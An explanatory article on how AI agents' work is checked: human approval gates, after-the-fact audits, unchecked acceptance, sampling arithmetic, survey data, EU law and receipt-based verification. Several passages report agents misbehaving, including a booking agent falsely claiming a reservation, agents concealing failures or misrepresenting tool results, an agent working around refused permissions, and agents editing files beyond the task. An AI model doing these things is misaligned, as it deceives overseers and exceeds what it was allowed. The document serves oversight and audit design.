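# Human review, after-the-fact audit and unchecked acceptance of AI agents' work

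## What an agent's run is and the three ways to accept its output

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking actions through tools. A tool is any software the model can operate, such as a command line, a mailbox or a payment system. A chatbot returns text and leaves the user to act on it, while an agent runs the command or sends the message itself. Agents work quickly, and several can work at once, so they soon produce more output than anyone can read. The user has three basic ways to accept it: have a person review the work before it takes effect, have the complete run audited after it ends, or accept the output unchecked.

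### Agents, actions, runs and transcripts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop in its post *Trustworthy agents in practice*. The model plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished the task or needs something from a person. An action is one use of a tool within that loop. A run is everything the agent does on one task, from the instruction to the final output. The transcript is the stored record of the run's instructions, tool calls, results and output.

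Suppose a website lets people log in with an empty password, and an engineer tells a coding agent to fix it. The agent reads the files that handle logins, edits one of them, runs the tests, perhaps edits again, and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before merging it into the code base. Each time the agent reads a file, edits one or runs the tests, it takes one action. The task comes from Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which also lists ways to check the result. Two tests try an empty password and a missing one, a program scans the code for known kinds of fault, and a language model grades the code's quality against written criteria.

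The guide's office example is a refund for a frustrated customer. The agent verifies the customer's identity, looks up the policy, issues a refund of up to 100, and sends a confirmation. These actions reach the outside world during the run. The coding agent's edits can wait in a pull request until someone merges them, but a refund can't be held for approval unless someone builds a step for that.

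Anthropic also separates the transcript from the outcome, meaning the final state of the systems the agent worked on. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A reader who sees only the closing message would accept that run. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on oversight, cites research in which agents misrepresented what a tool had returned or wrote reports that concealed failures.

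### Three options

| Option | When the check happens | Who or what performs it | Can it still stop the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Before an action or output takes effect | A person, whose approval is required | Yes |
| Post-hoc audit | After the complete run has ended | Tests, a model judge or a person | Not for actions already executed; for the final output, only if someone is holding it back |
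| Unchecked acceptance | Never | Nobody and nothing | No |

In human review, the work stops until a person approves it. The person may approve single actions as the agent requests them (per-action approval), a plan at the start, or the finished product at the end. Baum and Laux (2026) call this a gate in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a classification of human roles in AI systems, because there is no output without the person's contribution. They contrast it with a switch, where the system goes ahead by default but a person can override it. A system that executes a suggestion only after a human approves it has a gate, while one that executes it unless a human vetoes it within thirty seconds has a switch. An interrupt button alone therefore doesn't count as human review here, since the run goes through whether or not anyone is watching.

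In a post-hoc audit, the auditor examines the whole run after it ends. The auditor can be a set of tests, a person, or a model judge, a language model asked to assess another model's output or transcript. According to Baum and Laux, whether the audit can still prevent harm depends on whether the particular output has taken effect, however much time has passed. Someone who reads a batch of decisions before their release can still stop any of them, but reading last week's logs can only lead to changes in how the system behaves in future.

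An audit of the login fix can keep bad code out of the product as long as nobody has merged the pull request, but it cannot undo a file deletion the agent made during the run. An audit of the refund run comes after the money has been sent, though it may prompt the company to ask for the money back or rewrite the agent's instructions. The options can also overlap. An engineer who reads the complete transcript before merging is both auditing the run and reviewing its output.

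Under unchecked acceptance, no person, test or model examines the work. Limits may still apply, such as the cap on refunds or read-only access to a database. Baum and Laux count such rules as a form of human control if people can revise them as they learn how the system behaves. These rules restrict in advance what the agent may do, but nobody checks whether, for example, a refund of 60 went to the right customer.

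### One deployment, several options

A user can choose different options for different work. Anthropic documents several permission modes for Claude Code, its coding agent. In Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Another mode lets it edit files in the working directory without asking, which suits people who would rather review the changes afterwards. In plan mode, the agent generally cannot edit the source code until the user has approved a written plan, and the user then decides whether to approve each edit as well. Another mode skips nearly all prompts.

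Current versions start sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code in another mode by default. In this mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions before they run and blocks some, including those that go beyond the user's request. This fits none of the three options cleanly, because no person has to approve the actions, but a model checks them, and it does so too early for the check to be an audit of the finished run. Anthropic warns that the mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review on sensitive operations.

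An engineer can let every action through without a prompt and still read each line of the pull request. The actions and the final output then fall under different options. This distinction also matters when interpreting usage statistics. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users turn on full automatic approval more often as they gain experience, but that figure covers actions and doesn't show how carefully the same users read the resulting code.

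At a refund desk, by contrast, the agent might look up orders unchecked, while a staff member approves any payment above a set amount and someone audits a sample of transcripts each week. Aalto University's course text *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* supports handling the payment separately. It argues that review checks quality while approval preserves authority, so a person should keep the final decision on actions such as changing important records, even where the agent usually gets them right.

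### What "human-in-the-loop" covers

Much of the literature calls human review "human-in-the-loop", but the term is broader. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three traditions in which the human has different jobs. In aviation the human prevents harm, in autonomous weapons the human authorises the use of force, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback that trains a model. In agent deployments these jobs have merged.

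Review itself can range from a one-second click on "approve" to an hour of expert reading. What reviewers can catch depends on what they see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch an error in the details of a single tool call. On the refund desk, the plan could be sound but the account number wrong. A required click is still a gate under Baum and Laux's definition, however routine it has become, because the definition depends on whether the person's approval is necessary, not on how much attention they pay.

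The same breadth affects one of the largest counts available. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public programming interface, Anthropic found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way". A Claude model classified each call from the surrounding context. The figure may include human checks that amounted to very little, and it may leave out reviews that customers carried out later in their own systems, which Anthropic could not see.

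### Four rates for comparing checks

Four rates make it possible to compare checks without leaning on the phrase. Imagine, with invented numbers, a shop whose agent handles 1,000 refunds.

- Coverage is the share of actions or runs that receive a given check. If the shop audits 400 of the 1,000 runs, coverage is 40%.
- The error rate is the share of runs that contain an error that matters, before any check. If 50 runs paid the wrong amount or the wrong person, it is 5%.
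- The miss rate is the share of erroneous runs or actions that a check lets through. If the audit examines 20 faulty runs and passes 4 of them, it is 20%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs or actions that a check flags. If the audit examines 380 sound runs and flags 38, it is 10%.

If the shop picks the 400 runs at random, it can expect about 20 of the 50 faulty ones to be among them. The audit catches 16. Four slip past it and another 30 never come up for audit, which leaves 34 faulty refunds in 1,000. Write *e* for the error rate, *c* for coverage and *m* for the miss rate, and the share of all runs that are faulty and still get through is

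*e* × (1 − *c* × (1 − *m*)) = 0.05 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.034.

Most of what remains comes from low coverage, so a more accurate audit of the same 400 runs would help only a little. False alarms also add work. Someone has to investigate 54 flagged runs, and 38 of them are sound, because sound runs far outnumber faulty ones.

The formula also shows why coverage alone is a poor measure of human review. With no check, *c* is 0 and every error gets through. If a person must approve every run and always clicks "yes", coverage is 100%, but so is the miss rate, and just as many errors get through as with no check. The formula also gives the same weight to catching a faulty refund in a later audit as to preventing it, although preventing it is worth more.

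An agent's accuracy also doesn't determine how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one system needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other needed 29.6%.

### What deployed systems use

The broadest picture of current practice comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), for which Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 development teams between April and November 2025. They recruited survey respondents through agent conferences, an online course and professional networks. Of the 306 valid responses, they kept 86 that described systems in production or in a pilot phase. The interviews covered 14 systems in production and 6 pilots, including tools for insurance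 claims, chemical data and the repair of failing computer services.

Among respondents with a deployed system, 31 answered an optional question about which methods gave them confidence that their system consistently produced high-quality output. They could choose several methods. Human verification was chosen by 74% (23 systems), model judges by 52% and fixed rules by 42%. Some 39% combined a model-based check with a human one.

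Pan and colleagues summarise this as dependence "primarily" on human evaluation, which slightly overstates the result, because respondents were not asked which method they relied on most. The human category was also broad, covering expert review, manual citation checks, crowd ratings and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. A team that red teamed its system before launch and has never read an output since could have ticked the box. The 52% may be similarly broad, because the questionnaire listed model judges alongside other model-based checks, such as generating several answers and comparing them.

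Every interviewed team that used a model judge paired it with people. The judge gives each response a confidence score, low-confidence responses go to experts, and the team keeps checking a random sample of the high-confidence ones. A team that automates insurance claims and another that assists cloud engineers both described this arrangement. Without the random sample, a team could not learn how many errors the judge passes with high confidence.

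Other teams don't let the agent change the live system directly. In one, the agent recommends a repair to a running service and an engineer carries it out. Another team has an agent that migrates old code. The agent works freely in an isolated copy of the system, and the team merges the result only after automated tests. This is an after-the-fact audit in which the output is held back until it has been checked. Short runs are also common, with 68% of the 60 deployed systems that had an answer on this point taking at most ten steps before a person has to intervene.

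None of this shows whether the review changed any outcomes. Pan and colleagues relied on what developers told them and did not audit the systems directly, though they are pursuing that in follow-up work. Their sample probably over-represents their own professional networks, and the answers date from 2025. The published results do not give the share of outputs that reviewers read, the time they spent, or the errors they caught and missed. Some teams would have struggled to supply such figures. With the insurance agents, for example, the real feedback comes through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals, long after someone has accepted the output.

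## The case for a human reviewer

Defenders of human review argue that even a reviewer who misses some errors brings something to the decision that a test or a model judge lacks. The reviewer knows what was wanted even where the instruction left it out, has the authority to accept the consequences, and can answer for them afterwards. Regular review should also leave the reviewer with enough understanding of the work to take over when the agent fails. How much of this a reviewer can use depends on when in the agent's run they are asked to approve.

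### Approving an action, a plan or a finished change

When the agent fixing the empty-password bug works under per-action approval, the engineer sees a request to edit a particular file or run a particular command. She can refuse it or allow it once, and some tools also let her allow similar actions for the rest of the session. She is judging a single step, often without knowing why the agent chose it or whether she could undo it.

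In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how software practitioners handle AI agents' permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. Most said they check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) or when the request is unexpected (63.6%). The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the real share of careful readers may well be lower.

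A refusal can also rule out less than the engineer thinks. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the original refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish "don't read this password file" from "don't do anything that requires the password". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a monograph on running such systems, similarly distinguishes advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, which ties the decision to the point where the system enforces it.

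When the engineer approves a plan instead, she reads what the agent proposes to do before it has changed anything. She can narrow the scope, reject the approach or add a constraint she forgot to mention, and one sentence is enough to change the agent's direction. She cannot inspect the code, because none exists yet, so her approval is useful only to the extent that the agent follows the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that it would, treating the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions.

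A pull request shows the reviewer the finished change: the edited lines, a description, and usually the results of automated tests. She can ask questions, demand more tests, have the change split into smaller pieces, rewrite part of it or refuse to merge. The edited lines don't show her which files the agent read while it worked.

Practitioners mix these forms with looser supervision. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, which let respondents choose several answers, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, 52.3% check the result at the end, 40.2% let the agent run with little monitoring, and 30.8% review changes step by step.

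### Knowing what the instruction left out

Users leave much of what they want out of their instructions. An engineer who asks for a login fix doesn't add that the agent should leave the neighbouring project alone. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another gave an agent full permission, and it added extra files and edited the README. Both agents may have stayed within their permissions, in which case a system that checks only permissions would have found nothing to report. Recognising the problem took someone who knew what the task was supposed to include.

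In the survey, 67.3% of respondents said they are less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task. Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, nobody can list and test every possible sequence of actions before deployment. They also say that reading outputs misses some kinds of error, and conclude that people need to judge an agent's actions while it is still running.

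The missing intent could instead be written down, or a second model could compare each action with the user's request, as Claude Code's classifier does. Salerno and colleagues note that permission systems increasingly take the user's instructions into account, and that their interviewees still encountered overreach. This is evidence that current tools miss cases, but it doesn't show that only a person could catch them. The argument also favours review by the person who wrote the instruction, because they know what it left out. A colleague who opens the pull request later may have to guess.

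### Authority and accountability

Aalto's course text reserved some decisions for a person even where the agent usually gets them right. When the refund agent deals with a customer who is owed more than the cap, the person responsible for the shop's money has to decide whether the shop will bear the loss. Practitioners set similar limits. In the permissions survey, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it root access (full control of the machine). Only 23.4% ruled out deletion. Even when one interviewee thought a deletion was justified, they preferred to do it themselves, and they relied on backups in case of mistakes.

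Jarmak turns this into a design rule in which an agent earns wider authority one step at a time within a defined class of actions. A good record in one class does not count toward authority in another, so an agent that has edited a thousand files without trouble has not earned the right to send payments. Under the rule, some actions always need approval, however good the agent's record.

Accountability is a separate argument because it concerns what happens after the decision. If the login fix breaks in six months, someone has to explain why the code looks as it does and repair it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matched questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Unclear ownership was a leading reason to pause a review for 14.6% of them when a person had written the code and for 29.3% when an AI had.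 The share who especially wanted a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" rose from 16.3% for human code to 33.9% for AI code. Interest in a named maintenance owner hardly changed (13.8% and 12.6%), which suggests that reviewers wanted someone to have accepted responsibility and that listing an owner would not be enough.

Some open-source projects now require human involvement in AI-assisted contributions. Hora and Robbes, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), found policies on AI contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted work and 74% required human involvement.

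Accountability is unfair when an organisation appoints a reviewer mainly to have someone to blame. A clerk who has ten seconds per refund and cannot see the account number can be held responsible for a misdirected payment they could not have prevented. Jarmak would hold people responsible only where they have control. Mitchell and colleagues complain that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who have few of the means to do it.

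### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems for screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider either builds them into the system or specifies them for the organisation deploying it to implement.

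The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when it is wrong. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system.

Most of Article 14 describes what Baum and Laux call a switch, meaning that people must be able to intervene. It contains no general rule that someone must approve each output before it takes effect, which would be a gate. It comes closest to a gate for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Generally, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the Act allows exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks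 of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether a person can realistically do it at every decision.

The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that repairs a login page would ordinarily fall outside both groups, so for much of the work in this field the deployer still decides whether to have a reviewer.

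### What reviewers ask of AI-written code

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 78.2% of respondents had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. About 65% reported less initial trust in them than in human-written ones, 24% the same and 11% more. The larger difference was in the evidence they needed before approving. For a colleague's code, the most common answer was tests that cover the risky behaviour (41.0%), while 28.5% needed to reason through the critical cases themselves. For AI-written code, 23.8% chose tests and 55.2% needed to reason through the critical cases themselves.

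The same people were more likely to run or inspect tests when an AI had written the code (65.0% against 52.1%). Rahman and colleagues see no contradiction, because a reviewer can use tests to investigate a change without accepting them as grounds to merge it. An agent that misunderstood the task may write tests that repeat the misunderstanding. In the login example, the agent might test an empty password but not one consisting of a single space.

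Respondents were also more likely to block a change over unresolved doubt if AI had written the code. They considered a part of a change that was probably fine but that they had no time to verify. 43.9% would block the change until someone had resolved the question if the code was AI-written, compared with 19.4% if it was human-written. The share who would approve it and note the uncertainty was 5.5% for AI-written code and 19.8% for human-written code.

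When asked to explain, 158 of 225 respondents described AI-written changes as harder to approve. The most common reason was the agent's lack of project context, such as business rules or earlier design decisions (40.5%). Unclear intent and the lack of an accountable author each came up in 29.7% of the answers, and code that looks right but isn't came up in 29.1%. These answers support the argument from intent, since reviewers do notice when a change ignores something the project needs. They also show its limit, because reviewers who didn't write the instruction have to work out what its author wanted.

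Reviewers may be less strict in practice than they say. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, while more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions. The experiment tested single revisions without most of the context of a real pull request, such as an author to question, so it doesn't refute the survey. But it gives reason to doubt that the extra caution reviewers report fully carries over to their approval decisions.

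### Who does the reviewing

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* draws on the same survey of 239 people, so it adds detail but not a second sample. Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% of respondents had seen the number awaiting review go up, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. A contributor can now produce a plausible change in minutes and submit it without a rationale, a meaningful test or any commitment to maintain it. The reviewer then has to supply what is missing, and Rahman and colleagues call this burden reviewability debt. One respondent estimated that the author saves ten minutes while the reviewer spends an hour.

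Before they look at an AI-written change, two thirds of reviewers (66.5%) want it to pass its automated tests, 56.9% want a clear description, and 41.8% want to know that a particular person will maintain the code. Vague, generic descriptions lead 64.9% to postpone or skip a review, and 51.0% do so when a change is very large and nobody has broken it into parts.

Passing the tests is often not enough to get a change accepted. The survey asked how readily people would accept a passing change without further explanation. For a refactor, which is meant to reorganise code without changing its behaviour, 52.3% would probably accept a human-written version and 19.7% an AI-written one. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8.4% and 5.4%. Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship, because the AI question always came second and was worded slightly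 differently.

Some of the harm falls on people who never see the pull request. Reviewers traditionally use their comments to teach newcomers how a project works. When reviewing AI-written code, survey respondents ranked writing feedback lower and running the code themselves higher among the activities that take their time. Some had stopped writing educational comments on anything that looked like unedited AI output. The survey can't show that total review time rose, because respondents ranked activities and did not report hours.

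Few of them wanted to ban AI-written work. Their proposals would move effort back to the person who submits it. Of 171 usable suggestions for team rules, a third would require evidence suited to the type of change, such as a rollback plan for a database migration. Another 17.5% would limit volume, for example by capping how many AI-written pull requests one contributor can have open. A further 15.2% would send sensitive changes to someone with authority over that area, in line with the earlier argument that a reviewer needs the right to decide as well as the skill to check.

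### Keeping people able to review

The last argument for human review is that it keeps people familiar with the work, so that they can step in when the agent fails. Mitchell and colleagues want people to have that ability and think current agent designs erode it. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare case that needs a person.

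Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and trace the problem to what agents demand of their users. The user is trying to get a job done and must also judge each action, follow a plan with many steps and foresee side effects, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. Approval requests arrive whether or not the user has kept up, and the user's attention fades as the requests repeat. Over a longer period, people who hand over a task stop practising it and become worse at telling good work from bad.

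They also warn of a possible feedback loop, which they predict from known incentives. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are harder to check critically.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the job. Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, to avoid anchoring on it. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present the changes together, so that it interrupts reviewers less often. Employers could plant known errors to see whether reviewers still notice them, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly work without AI. Nobody who benefits from an approval should grant it. Mitchell and colleagues concede that tracking reviewers in this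 way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

One objection to human review is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Advocates of review reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Another objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. Advocates agree in part, but they point out that explanations can be wrong or misleading, and that no interface prevents fatigue in a long session. A third objection is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. Advocates respond that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail one of them.

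Mitchell and colleagues' argument is weakest where it applies evidence about using AI to overseeing it. Much of the evidence they cite concerns people who had AI help with a task, such as an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That supports the claim that delegation erodes skill, but it is less clear that reviewing erodes it further. If delegation is the cause, removing the reviewer would not restore the skill, and the most important remedy is regular practice without AI, which uses some of the time the agent was meant to save. Mitchell and colleagues call for research on whether such measures work with agents but do not report a trial of their own.

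## The case for auditing the finished run

Defenders of the post-hoc audit want to let the agent finish, have software check every run, and send people only the runs that look wrong or that the software can't settle. The software doesn't get approval fatigue, since it applies the same rule to the thousandth refund as to the first. An auditor also knows how the run turned out, while someone approving the third of twenty actions has to guess.

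### Building an audit

To audit its refund agent, the shop first has to keep the transcript of each run. Someone then writes down what counts as a successful refund. The payment should go to the customer who placed the order, match the amount the policy allows, and go out only once.

The next step is to check the end state. A script compares the payment provider's records with the order database, a process accountants call reconciliation, and flags any refund without a matching order. For the login fix, tests on the repaired page check that an empty password fails and a correct one still works. Checking the systems themselves would also catch the flight-booking agent that reported a reservation it never made.

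An agent can reach the right end state through steps it should not have taken. The refund agent might skip the identity check and still happen to pay the right customer. The audit therefore also needs rules about actions, such as "verify identity before paying" or "open no other customer's records", which a script can test against the transcript.

A script can't check some things, such as whether the agent explained a refusal fairly or whether a customer deserved an exception. The shop can give these questions to a model judge with written criteria, or to a person. Somebody also has to act on the runs that fail.

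All of these checks rely on a definition of success, and Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that trust in a check should depend on where that definition came from. In ordinary software verification, a person writes the specification and a tool tests the program against it, but a language model may produce both the work and the conditions for passing. Yin ranks lowest the checks in which the model declares its own success. Above them, in ascending order, are fixed rules taken from the text of the task, independent references such as a measured value or the result of running code, and properties that a formal system can prove. In one case, a checker that had passed all 42 of its unit tests went wrong because the model under examination had given it the wrong subproblems.

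Yin also separates correctness from completeness. Substituting 2 into the equation *x*² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution, but it doesn't reveal that −2 is another. Similarly, the shop could match every refund to an order and still miss a customer who was owed one and received nothing. To find that customer, the auditor has to start from the list of requests instead of the list of payments. Yin's case studies illustrate these distinctions more than they test them, and in two of the studies the extra checking didn't improve accuracy.

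### Records the agent cannot write

If the agent writes its own log, an invented tool call looks the same as a real one. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) gives the example of an agent that tells its user, "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline". The user has to trust that the agent searched the mailbox, that the search returned three emails, and that they were about the deadline.

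In Basu's system, NabaOS, the model sends every tool request to the runtime, the ordinary software around the model, which makes the call and stores a receipt. The receipt holds the tool's name, the time, the number of results, some key facts such as senders' names, and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the input and output. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model can't access. If the model cites a search that never happened, there is no valid receipt for it. If it reports five emails and the receipt records three, comparing the two reveals the discrepancy.

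NabaOS also asks the model to label each claim by its source. "Alice sent three emails" should match a receipt directly. "Alice seems worried" is an inference, so NabaOS can confirm only that the emails it is based on exist. A claim of "no emails found" needs a receipt showing zero results. Models supplied these labels in roughly 85% to 92% of responses, depending on the model, and NabaOS treats an unlabelled response as having no evidence.

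Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated responses, 1,200 of which contained planted errors. It detected 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that nothing had been found, and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Real errors may be harder to detect than ones planted in otherwise correct answers. In the published receipt format, the signature covers the hashes but not the result count or the extracted facts, so an auditor who wants to rely on those should keep the raw output, check it against its signed hash, and extract them again.

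A receipt can't show that the agent chose the right action, because a refund to the wrong account also produces a valid receipt. The runtime also can't issue receipts for tool calls inside someone else's system. For those calls, Basu instead repeats parts of the work, for instance by rerunning calculations or fetching every web page the agent cites. Fetching the pages caught 78.4% of invented web addresses.

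The principle can be applied without this particular system. The shop can get payment data from the payment provider's records instead of the agent's summary, and the engineer can get test results from the server that ran the tests.

### Choosing between code and a model judge

An auditor can check each requirement with fixed code or a model judge. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, uses the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. A code check takes microseconds, while a model judge takes seconds and the provider charges for the text it processes. If an audit covers every run, each requirement that needs a judge adds that time and expense to every run.

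A firm that uses a judge to compare dates wastes money, but using code to decide materiality is worse. The code might pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody would look again because the firm believes it has checked the requirement, a mistake Rhodes calls over-claiming.

To test whether models can sort the requirements into the two groups, Rhodes gave two Claude models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 832 requirements from six collections. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. On text from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, their agreement fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

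None of the four models was reliably cautious either. On the regulatory text, GPT-4o assigned to code only 1% of the requirements that needed judgement. On the rules of a working credit agent it assigned 71% of them to code, the worst result of the four, and the other three models also made this mistake more often on these rules. Rhodes blames the wording. One rule forbids the agent to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The field's name makes the rule look like a simple lookup, but the agent fills in that field itself, so reading it can't confirm that the customer consented.

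More detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. With worked examples and a decision procedure, the models agreed on 71 regulatory requirements they had previously disagreed on, but the agreed answer was right only 57.7% of the time. Always answering "code" would have been right 74.6% of the time.

Rhodes's alternative is to have the models propose which requirements code could check, then test the resulting code. A check qualifies only if it reads fields the agent can't write and its result changes when the relevant values change but not when the record is merely reworded. On the credit agent's rules, accepting whatever all four models agreed on moved 56.2% of the requirements to code, including seven that needed judgement. The tested version moved 27.4%, including three that did. It made fewer dangerous mistakes mainly because it left more work to the expensive judge.

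The credit agent supplied only 73 requirements. Rhodes counted 24 as needing judgement, but the rules' designers had marked 20 of these for both kinds of check, and counting those as judgement requirements inflates the over-claiming rates. The four models are no longer new, but a later reasoning model that Rhodes added over-claimed more often, on 92% of the credit agent's judgement requirements.

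The finding matters most to a firm that has to automatically sort thousands of rules written by someone else. A shop that audits refunds against its own policy can have a person sort a few dozen requirements once, before the audit.

### What a random sample can show

People can't read every run, so the shop may have someone read a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of all runs contains an error and the auditor reads *n* of them. Each run is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* are sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore

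1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Runs read | Error rate 5% | Error rate 1% | Error rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

If one run in a hundred is faulty, an auditor who reads 100 runs has a 63% chance of seeing an error. If one in a thousand is faulty, the chance is under 10%, yet an agent that handles a million refunds at that rate would get about 1,000 wrong.

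The same formula gives the meaning of a clean sample. Suppose the auditor has read *n* runs without finding an error and wants to know which error rates that makes implausible. By convention, a rate is implausible if a clean sample would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The boundary is where (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 1%, this gives 299 runs. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the upper bound on the error rate after *n* clean runs is roughly 3/*n*. About 300 clean runs are enough to put the error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence, and about 3,000 are needed to put it below about 0.1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty samples of 300 runs would come out clean.

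This works only if every run is equally likely to be selected. An auditor who reads the shortest transcripts, or the ones the agent marked as successful, learns little about the rest. The sample must also come from the agent now in use. If the shop switches to a new model or rewrites the instructions, 300 clean runs from the old version no longer support the bound.

The formula also assumes a reader who misses nothing. If the reader misses a fraction *m* of errors, *p* × (1 − *m*) replaces *p*. With a miss rate of 20% and an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding an error in 100 runs drops from 63% to 55%. The bound from 300 clean readings rises to about 1.25%.

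Sampling measures the error rate but corrects few of the errors. An auditor who reads 100 of 10,000 runs leaves about 99% of the faulty ones untouched. Advocates of auditing therefore combine sampling with automated checks on every run. People investigate the runs that the checks flag and read a random sample of those that pass, as the insurance-claims team interviewed by Pan and colleagues did. If they find no errors in that sample, they can put an upper limit on the rate of errors the checks miss.

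### Engineers who stopped reading every line

Programmers are well placed to audit this way, because tests are easy to repeat and a bad change is often easy to undo. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), a post written with two colleagues, describes how the developers of Anthropic's coding agent handed most of the reading to machines. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. In Anthropic's main shared repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, the number of changes per day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Wang considers line-by-line human review at this kind of pace extremely difficult, if not impossible.

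Wang argues that whether a person has read the code is a poor guide to its safety, and that it is more useful to ask what could go wrong with a particular change and which check would catch it. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. It tracks how many human approvals and comments each change needs and how long it waits for a person. It also tracks how often someone has to revert (undo) a merged change and how often incidents occur. If those rates rise, the team has saved no human time, because people spend it on repairs instead.

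Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the edits without the first agent's context. Several agents then search the pull request for bugs while others vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the post, the team then uses a classifier to rate each change's risk and decide whether a person must approve it. Low-risk changes, such as edits to documentation, need no human approval if they pass the automated reviews. Ordinary product changes need approval from one person, and the riskiest code needs approval from two. A second classifier can request human approval even when the risk rating doesn't require it.

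Anthropic's employees usually try new behaviour before customers get it, and the team can switch off a faulty feature without a new release. After an incident, the team asks which check should have caught the problem. A test or rule added in response can apply to every later change, whereas a lesson learned by one reviewer may stay with that person.

From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. That is encouraging, but the total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes. Reverts also leave out errors that nobody noticed or that someone fixed with a new change. Anthropic sells a version of the review system, and there was no comparison group, so the figures show that the approach can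 work for this team but not how much of the improvement it caused.

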